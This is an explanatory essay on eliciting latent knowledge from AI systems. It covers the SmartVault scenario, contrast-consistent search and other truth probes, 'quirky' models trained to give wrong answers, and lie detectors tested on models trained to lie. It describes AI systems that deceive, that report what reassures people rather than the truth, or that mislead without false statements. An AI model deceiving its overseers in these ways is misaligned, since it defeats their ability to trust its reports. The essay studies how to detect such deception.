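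The 70% can be worked out from the agent's choices, but it may not be represented anywhere inside the agent. A lookup table could make the same choices, just as one could make the predictor's forecasts, and somebody would have to compare the table's entries to get the 70%. A real agent needs something more compact, and a model of the door is a good candidate, but the theorem doesn't identify a vehicle that researchers could find and edit. It therefore supports the claim that capable agents must be sensitive to how their world works, which is weaker than the claim that they have a structural representation of it.

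The theorem also doesn't directly apply to the SmartVault. It assumes that the agent sees the full state of the world, whereas the problem with the diamond arises because nobody does. And the agent's choices reveal what it expects only if it is actually trying to reach the goals it has been given.

### Asking a network with a patchy model

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, suggest distinguishing three kinds of understanding instead of asking whether language models understand. One of these, conceptual understanding, means having a single internal feature for the many ways a thing can appear. They cite a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When the researchers amplified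 the feature, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge.

State-of-the-world understanding links such features into facts and tracks changes. Principled understanding replaces memorised cases with a single mechanism that covers them all. Beckmann and Queloz find a sign of principled understanding in grokking, where a network memorises its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts getting new examples right while becoming simpler internally.

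By these standards, Othello-GPT has a good deal of state-of-the-world understanding, since it tracks the board, but the local rules make principled understanding doubtful. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that these networks differ radically from people because they have "parallel mechanisms". The late positions in Othello look like an example. This matters for a reporter because two mechanisms can give conflicting results. If a shortcut classifies a move as legal but the internal board implies it is illegal, there may be no single answer to what the network knows about that move.

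Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a network can fail a test for unrelated reasons even when it has the ability being tested, just as it can pass by relying on shallow patterns. In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict whole Othello boards and found that the predicted boards were often wrong in places but still had the right set of legal moves. They concluded that the networks recover "enough of" the board to find the next move. A reporter for such a network could be reliable about legal moves but unreliable about a disc in the corner.

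The orbit study closely resembles an attempt to train a reporter. Researchers took a network that predicted positions and used some correct answers about forces to train it to give the rest. It always produced an answer, but the answers followed a different law in each set of solar systems. The network probably had no information about forces in a usable form, so it had little to report. An honest reporter would need some way to signal this, and training it only on questions with known answers gives it no practice in doing so.

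The compression test suggests a partial check that doesn't require anyone to know the truth. Researchers could find two different histories that leave the vault in the same state, such as two orders in which a guard locks the same doors, and ask the reporter the same questions after each. If the answers differ, at least one of them is wrong. Matching answers would prove less, since a human simulator could also be consistent.

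Where the gaps fall also matters, because the networks trained on shortest routes failed off those routes, and the SmartVault's search explores unusual action sequences. Training the predictor on a much wider range of action sequences should help, as training on random routes did in Manhattan. But random commands would almost never produce an elaborate theft, so the predictor's model may still be least accurate for the plans that people most need to ask about.

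## Probes that look for truth inside language models

A consistency check can be used to train a reporter as well as to test one. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues used consistency to look for a truth direction in a language model's activation space. A direction is a list of weights, one for each number in an activation. The weighted sum of those numbers is a score for how far the activation lies along the direction. If true statements get high scores and false ones get low scores, the direction separates truth from falsehood.

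Any linear probe looks for such a direction, but most learn it from labelled examples. Burns and colleagues wanted to avoid using labels because people can't supply them for questions a model knows more about than they do.

### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) turns each yes-or-no question into two texts. For "Are cats mammals?", x⁺ is the question followed by "Yes" and x⁻ is the question followed by "No". One of the two answers must be right, and CCS doesn't require a label showing which.

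The language model processes both texts, and the researchers record an activation for each. These activations differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove that difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then turns each adjusted activation φ(x) into a number between 0 and 1:

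p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

Here θ is the direction, b is a constant and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is meant to be the probability that the answer in the text is right. Training adjusts θ and b to lower the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make this term zero by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term pushes the smaller probability towards zero. For the question about cats, some possible probes would score as follows.

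| Probe | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards "Yes" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Accepts both answers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| Certain of "Yes" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certain of "No" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Burns and colleagues get an answer by averaging p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). For the probe in the top row, this gives (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

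The bottom two rows have the same loss, so the loss can't determine which end of the direction stands for truth. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher accuracy, which requires some labels. They also describe a way to choose without labels, using statements joined by "and".

CCS got 71.2% of answers right on average across five language models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one of the two options, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. These models are now small and old, so the figures are mostly of historical interest.

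Another result came closer to eliciting latent knowledge. When Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS applied to it stayed high, at 83.8%. The model seems to have represented correct answers that it did not give. However, they noticed that correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the unusual prompt may have confused the model rather than led it to imitate mistakes.

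### Any property will do

Burns and colleagues expected CCS to find truth because few other features of a model would be so consistent across a statement and its negation. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that the CCS loss doesn't favour truth.

Take any property of questions, such as having an even number of letters. Let h be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, and suppose that a probe gives p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Its loss on every question is

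[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The first term is zero because it is (h − h)², and the second because either h or 1 − h is zero. This probe answers "Yes" whenever the number of letters is even, and no probe can have a lower loss. There are 2ⁿ ways of answering n yes-or-no questions, and all of them have zero loss. A second theorem extends this to probes whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. With a small correction to the loss, for any probe and any other set of answers, there is a probe with the same loss that gives those answers.

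The theorems don't show that CCS will find an arbitrary property, since a linear probe may be unable to compute it and training may settle on something else. But if CCS does find truth, the reason must be that truth is prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when something else is more prominent.

They gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. The accuracy of CCS in classifying the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead sorted the prompts by the added word with 100% accuracy.

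A probe can do this by responding to a combination of words, as a comment in *Discussion*, an online thread about the paper, explains. It can give a 1 to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed", and a 0 to the other two combinations. Responding to "Banana" alone wouldn't work, because both texts in a pair end with the same word, and giving both a 1 would produce a loss of 2. Subtracting the averages doesn't remove the combined feature, because each average covers both words equally.

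Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the random words with a person's opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. CCS predicted Alice's opinion, largely regardless of the review. In a subtler version, the task was to name the topic of a text, and Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. The prompt didn't state her answer to the final question, yet almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer she would have given.

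This looks like a simple human simulator, since the probe's output matches what someone in the text believes. But Farquhar and colleagues say they don't know whether the probe tracks Alice's opinion even here. In the version with film reviews, it might only detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end of the text.

The consistency loss may contribute little to the accuracy of CCS. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which points vary most, without using consistency. Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences between paired activations and got 70.1% of answers right, close to the 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agree more often than their accuracies alone would imply. Most of the accuracy seems to come from comparing two texts that differ only in the answer.

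*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove the distractions by changing how CCS normalises the activations, but acknowledges that the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge either. Researchers could also let an unsupervised method suggest several candidates and choose between them using easy questions with known answers, which is one of the ideas in *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, a 2026 follow-up. This would rule out the banana feature but not a good human simulator, which also gets all the easy questions right.

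In a post about their paper, Farquhar and colleagues give a 70% probability that methods using a richer set of consistency rules won't be directly helpful. They argue that a language model has to predict what many kinds of people will write, so it probably has features for many people's beliefs, and those beliefs are roughly consistent too.

### The word "not"

Labels rule out many properties, but not all of them. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS and a supervised probe by Azaria and Mitchell on a 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. In particular, probes trained on plain statements failed on statements containing "not".

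Four statements are enough to see how this can happen.

| Statement | True? | Are the two places closely associated? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No |

A probe trained on statements like the top two can learn either truth or association, because the two columns match for those statements. If it learns association, it gets every statement like the bottom two wrong.

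*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports this pattern. It measures probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe always ranks false statements above true ones. Probes trained on simple statements without negation were almost perfect on similar statements from the fourth layer on. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 between the fourth and tenth layers and recovered only in the middle of the network. Testing the probes only on the kind of statements they were trained on would not have revealed this difference.

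Training on both kinds of statement partly remedies this failure. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested this with simple, uncontroversial claims about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and found that probes generalised better when trained on statements together with their opposites. In the two larger Llama-2 models, probes trained only on claims that one number is larger or smaller than another correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish translations as true or false.

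Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes only measured how likely a text was. For plain statements about cities, the probability that the largest model gave to a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the model ranks "France" as the most likely next word after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the statement false. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets of statements like these, so the truth probes must have detected something more than likelihood.

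### Turning false into true

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the model uses the direction. They gave it a few Spanish translations labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE" and a new one to label. While the model processed the new statement, they added the truth direction to its activations or subtracted it from them at a few places near the statement's end.

They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means the edit did nothing and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse. The table gives some results for the Llama-2 model with 13 billion weights.

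| What the probe learned from | How the researchers found the direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities, plain and negated | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Larger and smaller numbers | Difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Larger and smaller numbers | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 |
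| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The difference of averages is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, fits the weights that best separate the two groups. It may tilt the direction to avoid interference from an unrelated feature.

The top row is good evidence that the model uses a state correlated with truth. It also goes further than most such experiments, because the direction was learned from statements about cities and tested on Spanish words. But the bottom row is a problem, because a direction learned from likely and unlikely text, which contains no factual claims, worked nearly as well for making the model treat false statements as true. Marks and Tegmark say they can't fully explain this, though truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 on plain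 Spanish translations, so an edit that makes a statement seem likelier might also make it seem truer.

Negated translations could help to separate truth from likelihood, because the correlation between the two is −0.89 for those statements. If we made the same edits to them, a direction for truth should still push the answer towards "TRUE", but a direction for likelihood should often push it towards "FALSE".

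### Readable but not used

The second-to-last row of the table is striking for a different reason. The probe trained on numbers by logistic regression could tell true translations from false ones more than 95% of the time, yet moving activations along its direction had almost no effect on what the model answered. (In the model with 70 billion weights, the same procedure had a much larger effect.)

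A probe can read a property from activations that the network doesn't use to produce its answer. Suppose a network has two units that both output 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and the next layer multiplies the first unit's output by 5 and the second's by 0. A probe that reads only the second unit is perfectly accurate, but changing that unit doesn't change the network's answer. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so there may be many directions from which a probe can read a property that later layers read from elsewhere or don't use at all.

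A probe can also compute part of the answer itself, as the dispute over Othello-GPT showed. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech from a network's activations. In the control task, the same kind of probe has to learn random labels instead, with each word in the vocabulary keeping the same label wherever it appears. The network can't have represented labels that the researchers made up afterwards, so a probe that learns them must be memorising which word goes with which label. Hewitt and Liang call a probe selective if it does much better on the real task than on the control task.

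This is a useful check on the probe, but a selective probe can still detect information that the model never uses. The probe on the second unit could easily pass this check.

### Quirky models

To test whether probes can recover what a model doesn't say, researchers need a model that gives wrong answers to questions it could get right. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models by training eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of questions. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, the mistake was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, which meant rejecting 23 + 45 = 68 and accepting 23 + 45 = 78.

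Mallen and colleagues trained probes on prompts containing the name "Alice", then tested them on prompts containing "Bob". The model answers Alice's prompts correctly, so a probe trained on them could learn to track either the correct answer or the model's output. On Bob's prompts, the two differ. The probes in the middle layers mostly continued to track the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead.

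The paper's best-known figure, 89%, is easy to mistake for an accuracy. It is a share of a gap:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

All three quantities are AUROCs. The ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor from one trained on Bob's answers in his own prompts. A score of 0% would mean that the probe was as misleading as Bob, and 100% that it was as good as a probe on an honest model. The best method, logistic regression on paired texts like those used in CCS, recovered 89% of the gap.

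When Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest, this method reached an AUROC of 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. This test is closer to the situation that matters, where people can label only easy questions. CCS recovered 54% in the same test, but only 15% when it was trained on all the questions, including Bob's. That weakens the case for CCS, because its main attraction was that it could learn from questions nobody can label.

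These experiments resolve one doubt about truth probes, because a probe that contradicts the model's output can't merely be predicting that output. But Alice always gives the right answer, so the probes might still track what Alice would say rather than the truth. A model that has learned to answer as either person could represent Alice's answer even when the prompt names Bob. To separate truth from Alice's view, Mallen and colleagues would have needed questions that Alice gets wrong but the model could get right, and a way to train the probe without those questions.

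The correct answer may have survived in the middle layers because training added Bob's mistakes to models that could often already answer correctly, and in most of the experiments changed the weights only slightly. When Mallen and colleagues let training change all the weights, the share of the gap that their best method recovered fell modestly, from 76% to 69%. But a model that learned to mislead people over a much longer training might keep less of the truth in a form that a linear probe can read.

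### How well probes transfer

If a model had a single direction for truth, a probe that found it on one task should work on others. The evidence from 2025 is mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tested probes on three language models with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights. The probes transferred between sets of trivia questions but generally failed on new tasks, and the directions for different tasks were often at right angles to one another. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found much better transfer. Probes trained on simple factual statements judged answers to MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, better than probes trained on MMLU itself.

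These results may be less contradictory than they look. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* compares tasks using last-layer activations at the end of the model's own answer, but Mallen and colleagues and Burns and colleagues both found that middle layers generalise better than late ones. Simple statements may also make better training material, because they differ in little except truth. Still, a direction that transfers only from the right training material and at the right layer gives little assurance on tasks where nobody can check the answers.

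Lie detectors face a harder version of the same problem. According to a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Kretschmar and colleagues tested lie detectors on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies they published in 2025, and found that the detectors failed to generalise from one type of lie to another. One possible reason the post considers is that detectors often learn from lies researchers wrote for a model, rather than lies the model produced itself, and so pick up the wrong features.

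Testing a lie detector requires a model that believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that many models that other researchers had trained to lie didn't clearly meet this condition, so a detector that misses such a "lie" may not be wrong. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, had already questioned whether a disagreement between a probe and a model's output means the model is lying.

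Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to lie, then searched the reasoning that the models wrote before answering for evidence that they believed otherwise. Detectors worked better on more capable models when the models were prompted to lie, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities got sharply worse when training had instilled the lie. This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped to use probes on a deceptive model, since people would most want to catch models that learned to deceive in training. Cooney and colleagues conclude that existing detectors can't support confident claims about whether a model is lying.

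Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can reliably mislead people without stating anything false. The SmartVault's AI could do this by correctly reporting that the camera shows a diamond.

### MechELK

*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, claims to distinguish "genuine latent knowledge" from spurious correlation by adding a causal test. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into a small number of features, to pick out features that are more active when the model reads the correct answer than when it reads a wrong one. The "Verify" step nudges the activation slightly along each feature's direction, forwards and then backwards. A feature passes if this raises the probability of the correct answer enough. The last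 step adds the directions of the features that passed to the activation, and the model answers again.

An intervention is the right kind of test, but this one establishes less than Park and colleagues claim. It shows that adding a direction can steer the model towards an answer, but not that the model was already relying on that direction. The method also needs the correct answer to choose the features and to decide which pass, so the final accuracy may measure how easily one can push a model towards an answer one already has. A good control would be to repeat the whole procedure with a wrong answer. If the model gave that answer just as readily, the method would not have elicited any knowledge.

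Their definition of latent knowledge is too weak as well. It requires that the model answer wrongly, and that some set of weights give the activation for the right answer a higher score than the activation for any wrong one. Suppose there are two possible answers, with activations u for the right one and w for the wrong one. The weights u − w always satisfy the definition, because

(u − w) · u − (u − w) · w = |u − w|²

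which is positive unless the activations are identical. The weights w − u favour the wrong answer in the same way. Almost any model that gets a two-way question wrong would therefore count as having latent knowledge of the right answer.

Park and colleagues report average accuracies of 84.7% for MechELK and 78.5% for CCS, but their tables average to about 83% and 74%. They also credit CCS to Mallen and colleagues instead of Burns and colleagues. The preprint's results need to be reproduced independently before anyone relies on them, though these errors don't prove that the method fails.

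### What a truth direction tracks

A truth direction gives each statement a single number, but that number may track something that only correlates with truth, much as a smoke alarm also responds to steam. To find out, researchers test statements for which truth and the correlate differ. Negated sentences distinguish truth from association, and the Bob examples distinguish it from the model's output. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple statements can't distinguish truth from what is commonly believed. Eliciting latent knowledge needs this distinction most, and testing for it requires statements that people get wrong, for which they don't have the correct labels.

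CCS relies on a structural correspondence, but one too thin to avoid this problem. It requires the numbers assigned to a statement and its negation to add up to 1, so that a relation between the numbers matches a relation between the statements. For n questions, this rule allows 2ⁿ different sets of answers, just as the railway diagram matched the railway under six different pairings of dots and stations.

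Requiring a probe to obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" would not reduce the number of consistent ways to label unrelated claims as true or false. Two unrelated claims, A and B, can be true or false in four combinations, and each combination settles whether "A and B" and "A or B" are true. A probe that got both A and B wrong could therefore still obey every rule. For 100 unrelated claims, the rules leave 2¹⁰⁰ possible labelings.

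However, claims about a vault are related to one another. If a thief is carrying the diamond through the back door, then the diamond isn't on the pedestal, and a guard at that door could stop the thief. A model with an internal floor plan would have states related in the same ways, and researchers could use those states to test what a truth direction tracks. They could edit the state for the diamond's location and see whether the score for "The diamond is on the pedestal" changes, then restore it and edit the state for what the guards have seen. If the score changes with what the guards have seen rather than with the diamond's location, the probe has found a human simulator.

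## The difference between representing a claim and believing it

An experiment like this might find one state for the diamond's location and another for what the guards believe, since a capable model could easily have both. Suppose a language model can read and understand the vault's command log. The owner, who sees only the camera footage, is chatting with the model and has asked it to play a guard called Marlow, who lies whenever the thief is his brother. To write good replies, the model might use separate states for whether the diamond is on its pedestal, whether the owner thinks it is, and whether Marlow would say it is.

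| What happened | Is the diamond there? | Does the owner think so? | Would Marlow say so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A stranger took it on camera | No | No | No |
| Marlow's brother took it on camera | No | No | Yes |
| A stranger froze the camera and took it | No | Yes | No |

A structural account could count all three states as representations, as long as each belongs to a structure that matches its subject and the model uses the match. So the account can't be used to determine which of them is the model's own view. When the model writes Marlow's denials, it might believe that the diamond is gone, or it might just have several versions of events and no opinion about which is right.

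### Content, target and attitude

In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), the philosopher Robert Cummins distinguishes the content of a representation from its target and from the attitude a system takes to it. The content is how the representation depicts things. The target is whatever the system is using it to represent on a particular occasion, and an error is a mismatch between content and target. Even a perfect street map of Toronto will mislead someone who uses it to navigate Montreal. The attitude, such as belief or mere supposition, depends on what the system does with the representation.

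The model's three states may all have the same content, the diamond on its pedestal, but they have different targets. When a stranger freezes the camera and takes the diamond, the state for the owner's opinion is correctly "yes", because the owner still thinks the diamond is there. The model believes this about the owner just as it believes what it does about the vault. A human simulator may therefore report something the model believes, but report it about the owner's opinion when the question was about the diamond.

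Errors can help reveal which target a state has. Millière and Buckner describe a test for a model that wrongly predicts a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers check whether a probe reads "plural" from the activation, then shift the activation to "singular" and change nothing else. If the model now predicts the right verb, it had probably misrepresented the subject as plural.

The same test could work in the vault. Suppose a state has the value "yes" after a theft, and the model wrongly predicts that a guard who walks in will find the diamond. If switching the state to "no" corrects that prediction, the state probably misrepresented whether the diamond was there. If the state represented the owner's opinion instead, switching it would not correct the prediction about the guard and would spoil a correct prediction of the owner's next message. Millière and Buckner caution that such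 a test needs a prior theory of what the state is supposed to represent, which they would usually base on the model's training.

A state can also have the right target without being a belief. The SmartVault's predictor works through many plans that nobody will carry out, and for a bad plan it represents the pedestal as empty. It can do this without believing that the diamond is gone now. This causes no problem for the owner, who wants to know what would happen under the plan. It is a bigger problem with language models, which often continue stories, arguments and lies. A probe for truth may find only what is true in the story. A single activation may look the same whether the model is supposing a claim or believing it, since the two differ in what the model does next.

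### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when an internal state plays enough of the role of a belief to be called one. They propose four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each standard is a matter of degree. If no state in a language model meets them well, they think it probably isn't helpful to say that the model has beliefs.

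Accuracy requires the readings from a state to be mostly true on questions where people know the answer and expect the model to know it too. The idea is that true beliefs should help explain why the model performs so well. This rules out the state that represents what Marlow would say, if the test includes thefts by his brother. It doesn't rule out the state that represents the owner's opinion, because people can't correctly label the cases that fool them. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many other properties coincide with truth on any usable test, such as being true and easy to check online. Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed in this way. Their accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the set included negated statements.

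A test for coherence would have caught that failure. Coherence requires the readings to obey the rules of logic and probability, at least roughly, and to stay the same when someone rephrases a claim. Researchers can test for it without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model shouldn't be confident both that it does and that it doesn't. Coherence isn't enough, though, because a good liar is also coherent, and the owner is too, more or less.

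Herrmann and Levinstein also say that "believed by most Westerners" passes, but this isn't quite right, because a majority's opinions can be inconsistent. If one person believes both A and B, another believes only A, and a third believes only B, then most of them believe A and most believe B, but only one believes "A and B". A strict coherence test could therefore rule out some kinds of popular opinion, though not the opinion of one careful person.

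Uniformity requires that the same way of reading the state work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. It excludes a state that only tracks which of two numbers is larger. If a state met this standard well, people could use it on subjects where they have no answers to check against, which is what eliciting latent knowledge requires. But Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this standard is there for our convenience. A model could track the truth in a different way for each subject and still, in some sense, have beliefs. Uniformity also doesn't help to determine whether a state tracks the diamond or the owner's opinion about it, since a state that tracks people's opinions could work across most subjects too.

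The last standard, use, requires the model to use the state as a belief when it works out what to write. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple when it is raining, and it recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If it now recommends the newspaper, it was relying on the claim to make a decision, which is better evidence of belief than repeating the claim would be. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they have no general test for use, because nobody understands a language model's overall algorithm. An honest model and a deceitful one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would behave quite differently.

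Even the umbrella example doesn't rule out a human simulator. If the model recommends whatever the user will approve of, a state representing "the user thinks umbrellas keep people dry" would pass the same test. A model that has learned to please people may rely on such states a great deal, so all four standards together could pick out the state for the owner's opinion. This isn't really a fault in the standards, because they are meant to separate beliefs from states that aren't like beliefs at all, and the state for the owner's opinion is itself a belief about a person.

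Researchers could look instead at how the model's states depend on one another. While the camera works, the diamond's position affects what the owner thinks, but not the other way round. So if researchers switch the model's state for the diamond to "no", its state for the owner's opinion should change too, but switching the state for the owner's opinion should leave the state for the diamond unchanged. A state from which the model works out the others is plausibly its belief about the vault.

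There are two complications. An edit can only affect later layers, so the state for the diamond might survive only because the network computes it first. The model might also learn directly which pictures reassure people, instead of working out the owner's opinion from the diamond.

### Maps and sentences

Herrmann and Levinstein think of a belief as an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, or assigns it a level of confidence. This account suits a model that reads sentences, but the SmartVault's predictor only receives footage and commands. If the predictor represents the vault with something like a floor plan, it may not contain any sentences to tag.

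Floor plans and sentences differ in what they can easily express. The sentence "The diamond is not in the vault" leaves open where the diamond is. A plan that shows the diamond has to put it somewhere, and if the plan omits it, a reader can't tell whether the diamond is gone or whoever drew the plan forgot it. A plan can also be accurate in some places and wrong in others, so it is often odd to call a whole plan true or false. An advantage of plans is that answers people read correctly off a single plan can't contradict one another.

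A plan also determines the answers to questions nobody has asked. The floor plan with 20 rooms was enough to answer 4,750 questions about locked doors. It seems natural to say that a predictor with this plan knows all 4,750 answers, since each is easy to work out. But the plan also determines the shortest round for a guard who has to visit every room. Starting from a given room, the guard could visit the other 19 in 19! (about 1.2 × 10¹⁷) orders, and the predictor may never have compared any of them. It may therefore not know the shortest round, just as someone who has learned the rules of chess may not know the best opening move.

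It is reasonable to credit the predictor with only the consequences it works out itself when it makes forecasts. If it correctly predicts that a thief will find a door locked and take a longer way round, it has used that consequence of the plan, even if it had no state for it beforehand. If a reporter computed the guard's shortest round and the predictor had not, the reporter might tell the owner something true and useful, but the knowledge would be the reporter's.

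Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, follows the philosopher Martin Davies in using the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that a system uses without having it written down. She places it between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it looks the rule up, as a program with a database of facts does. It conforms to a rule if its outputs fit the rule. Conformity is too weak a test of knowledge because the same outputs can fit many rules. For example, a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs might be using their ears or their pupils.

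On Davies's account, a system tacitly knows a rule only if all the outputs that fit the rule have a single internal cause. The inputs and outputs must also have meanings, and inputs with similar meanings must share some property that triggers this cause. Davies thought networks like today's would fail the last requirement, because the activation for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding argues that similar activations are enough, and that language models produce similar activations for inputs with similar meanings.

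Her main evidence is the 2022 study by Meng and colleagues, who edited facts in the language model GPT-J. In one example, they changed the weights in one of the middle layers so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edits mostly carried over to other ways of asking the same question and did not change most unrelated facts. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, an edit would have changed the answer to only one wording of the question.

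The results were not perfect, and Budding calls the evidence preliminary. She also cites later work by Hase and colleagues, who found that edits in other places worked about as well. A successful edit therefore shows that a fact can be inserted in a certain place, but not that the old fact was stored there.

Still, looking for a common cause of a predictor's answers is a good way to find out whether it has a floor plan. If it does, removing one door from the plan should change the answers to all questions about routes through that door together, whereas changing one of 4,750 separate indicators would affect only one answer.

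However, tacit knowledge may fall short of belief. Budding notes that people are often unaware of what they know tacitly and can use it only in certain circumstances. A speaker may follow a rule of grammar perfectly when forming sentences but be unable to use it for anything else, whereas a belief has many uses. The model's state for the diamond is more like the speaker's grammar if the model uses it only to fill in the pedestal in the next picture, and more like a belief if the model also uses it to advise the owner and predict what the guards will find.

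In *Propositional interpretability in artificial intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers argues that researchers should try to interpret AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that the diamond is gone. He challenges them to develop "thought logging", a record of a system's relevant attitudes over time. Such a log would have to distinguish beliefs from suppositions, which a probe for truth doesn't do. For a predictor with a floor plan, it would also need a rule for which of the plan's many consequences to include.

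In *From task structures to world models* (2024), Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul distinguish two kinds of knowledge. They grant that language models gain "instrumental knowledge" by learning to produce the next word. They then ask how much of the kind of world model behind people's ordinary "worldly knowledge" it includes. The answer is then a matter of degree, which seems right given how patchy the models of Manhattan and Othello turned out to be. The SmartVault's predictor certainly has instrumental knowledge of footage, and the owner hopes that this includes worldly knowledge of the diamond.

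### One model for all the beliefs

Friedl and colleagues avoid much of this by assuming that everything an AI believes fits into a single causal model, a Bayes net with extra variables for the AI's decisions and the reward it receives. The AI's belief about the diamond is the set of probabilities the net assigns to the diamond's variable. The owner's opinion can have its own variable, so the honest answer and the human simulator's answer can both come from the same net. This fits the idea that they are beliefs about different things.

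One formal theory separates honesty from truthfulness, using football referees as an example. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If he repeats a wrong call from them, he is honest but not truthful. Another referee wrongly suspects his linesmen of taking bribes, so when they correctly report that a player was onside, he rules the player offside. He is also honest, because he says what he thinks. The first referee lacked the correct information, while the second had it but misjudged his linesmen.

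Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain technical assumptions, an AI's honest answers are exactly the true ones if its observations are enough to determine the answer and it is capable enough. That is encouraging for the SmartVault, because the predictor sees the commands. But in the earlier example, the predictor still gave the diamond a 5% chance of being in the room, so its honest answer that the diamond is gone would be wrong in one in 20 such cases.

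Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the AI's best guess, because today's language models mostly make plain assertions. This definition leaves out the AI's confidence, which the diamond's owner would want to know. A predictor that gives the diamond a 51% chance of being safe and one that gives it a 99.9% chance would both honestly answer "safe". Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that a question could also be a request for the probability, which would require a different definition of honesty.

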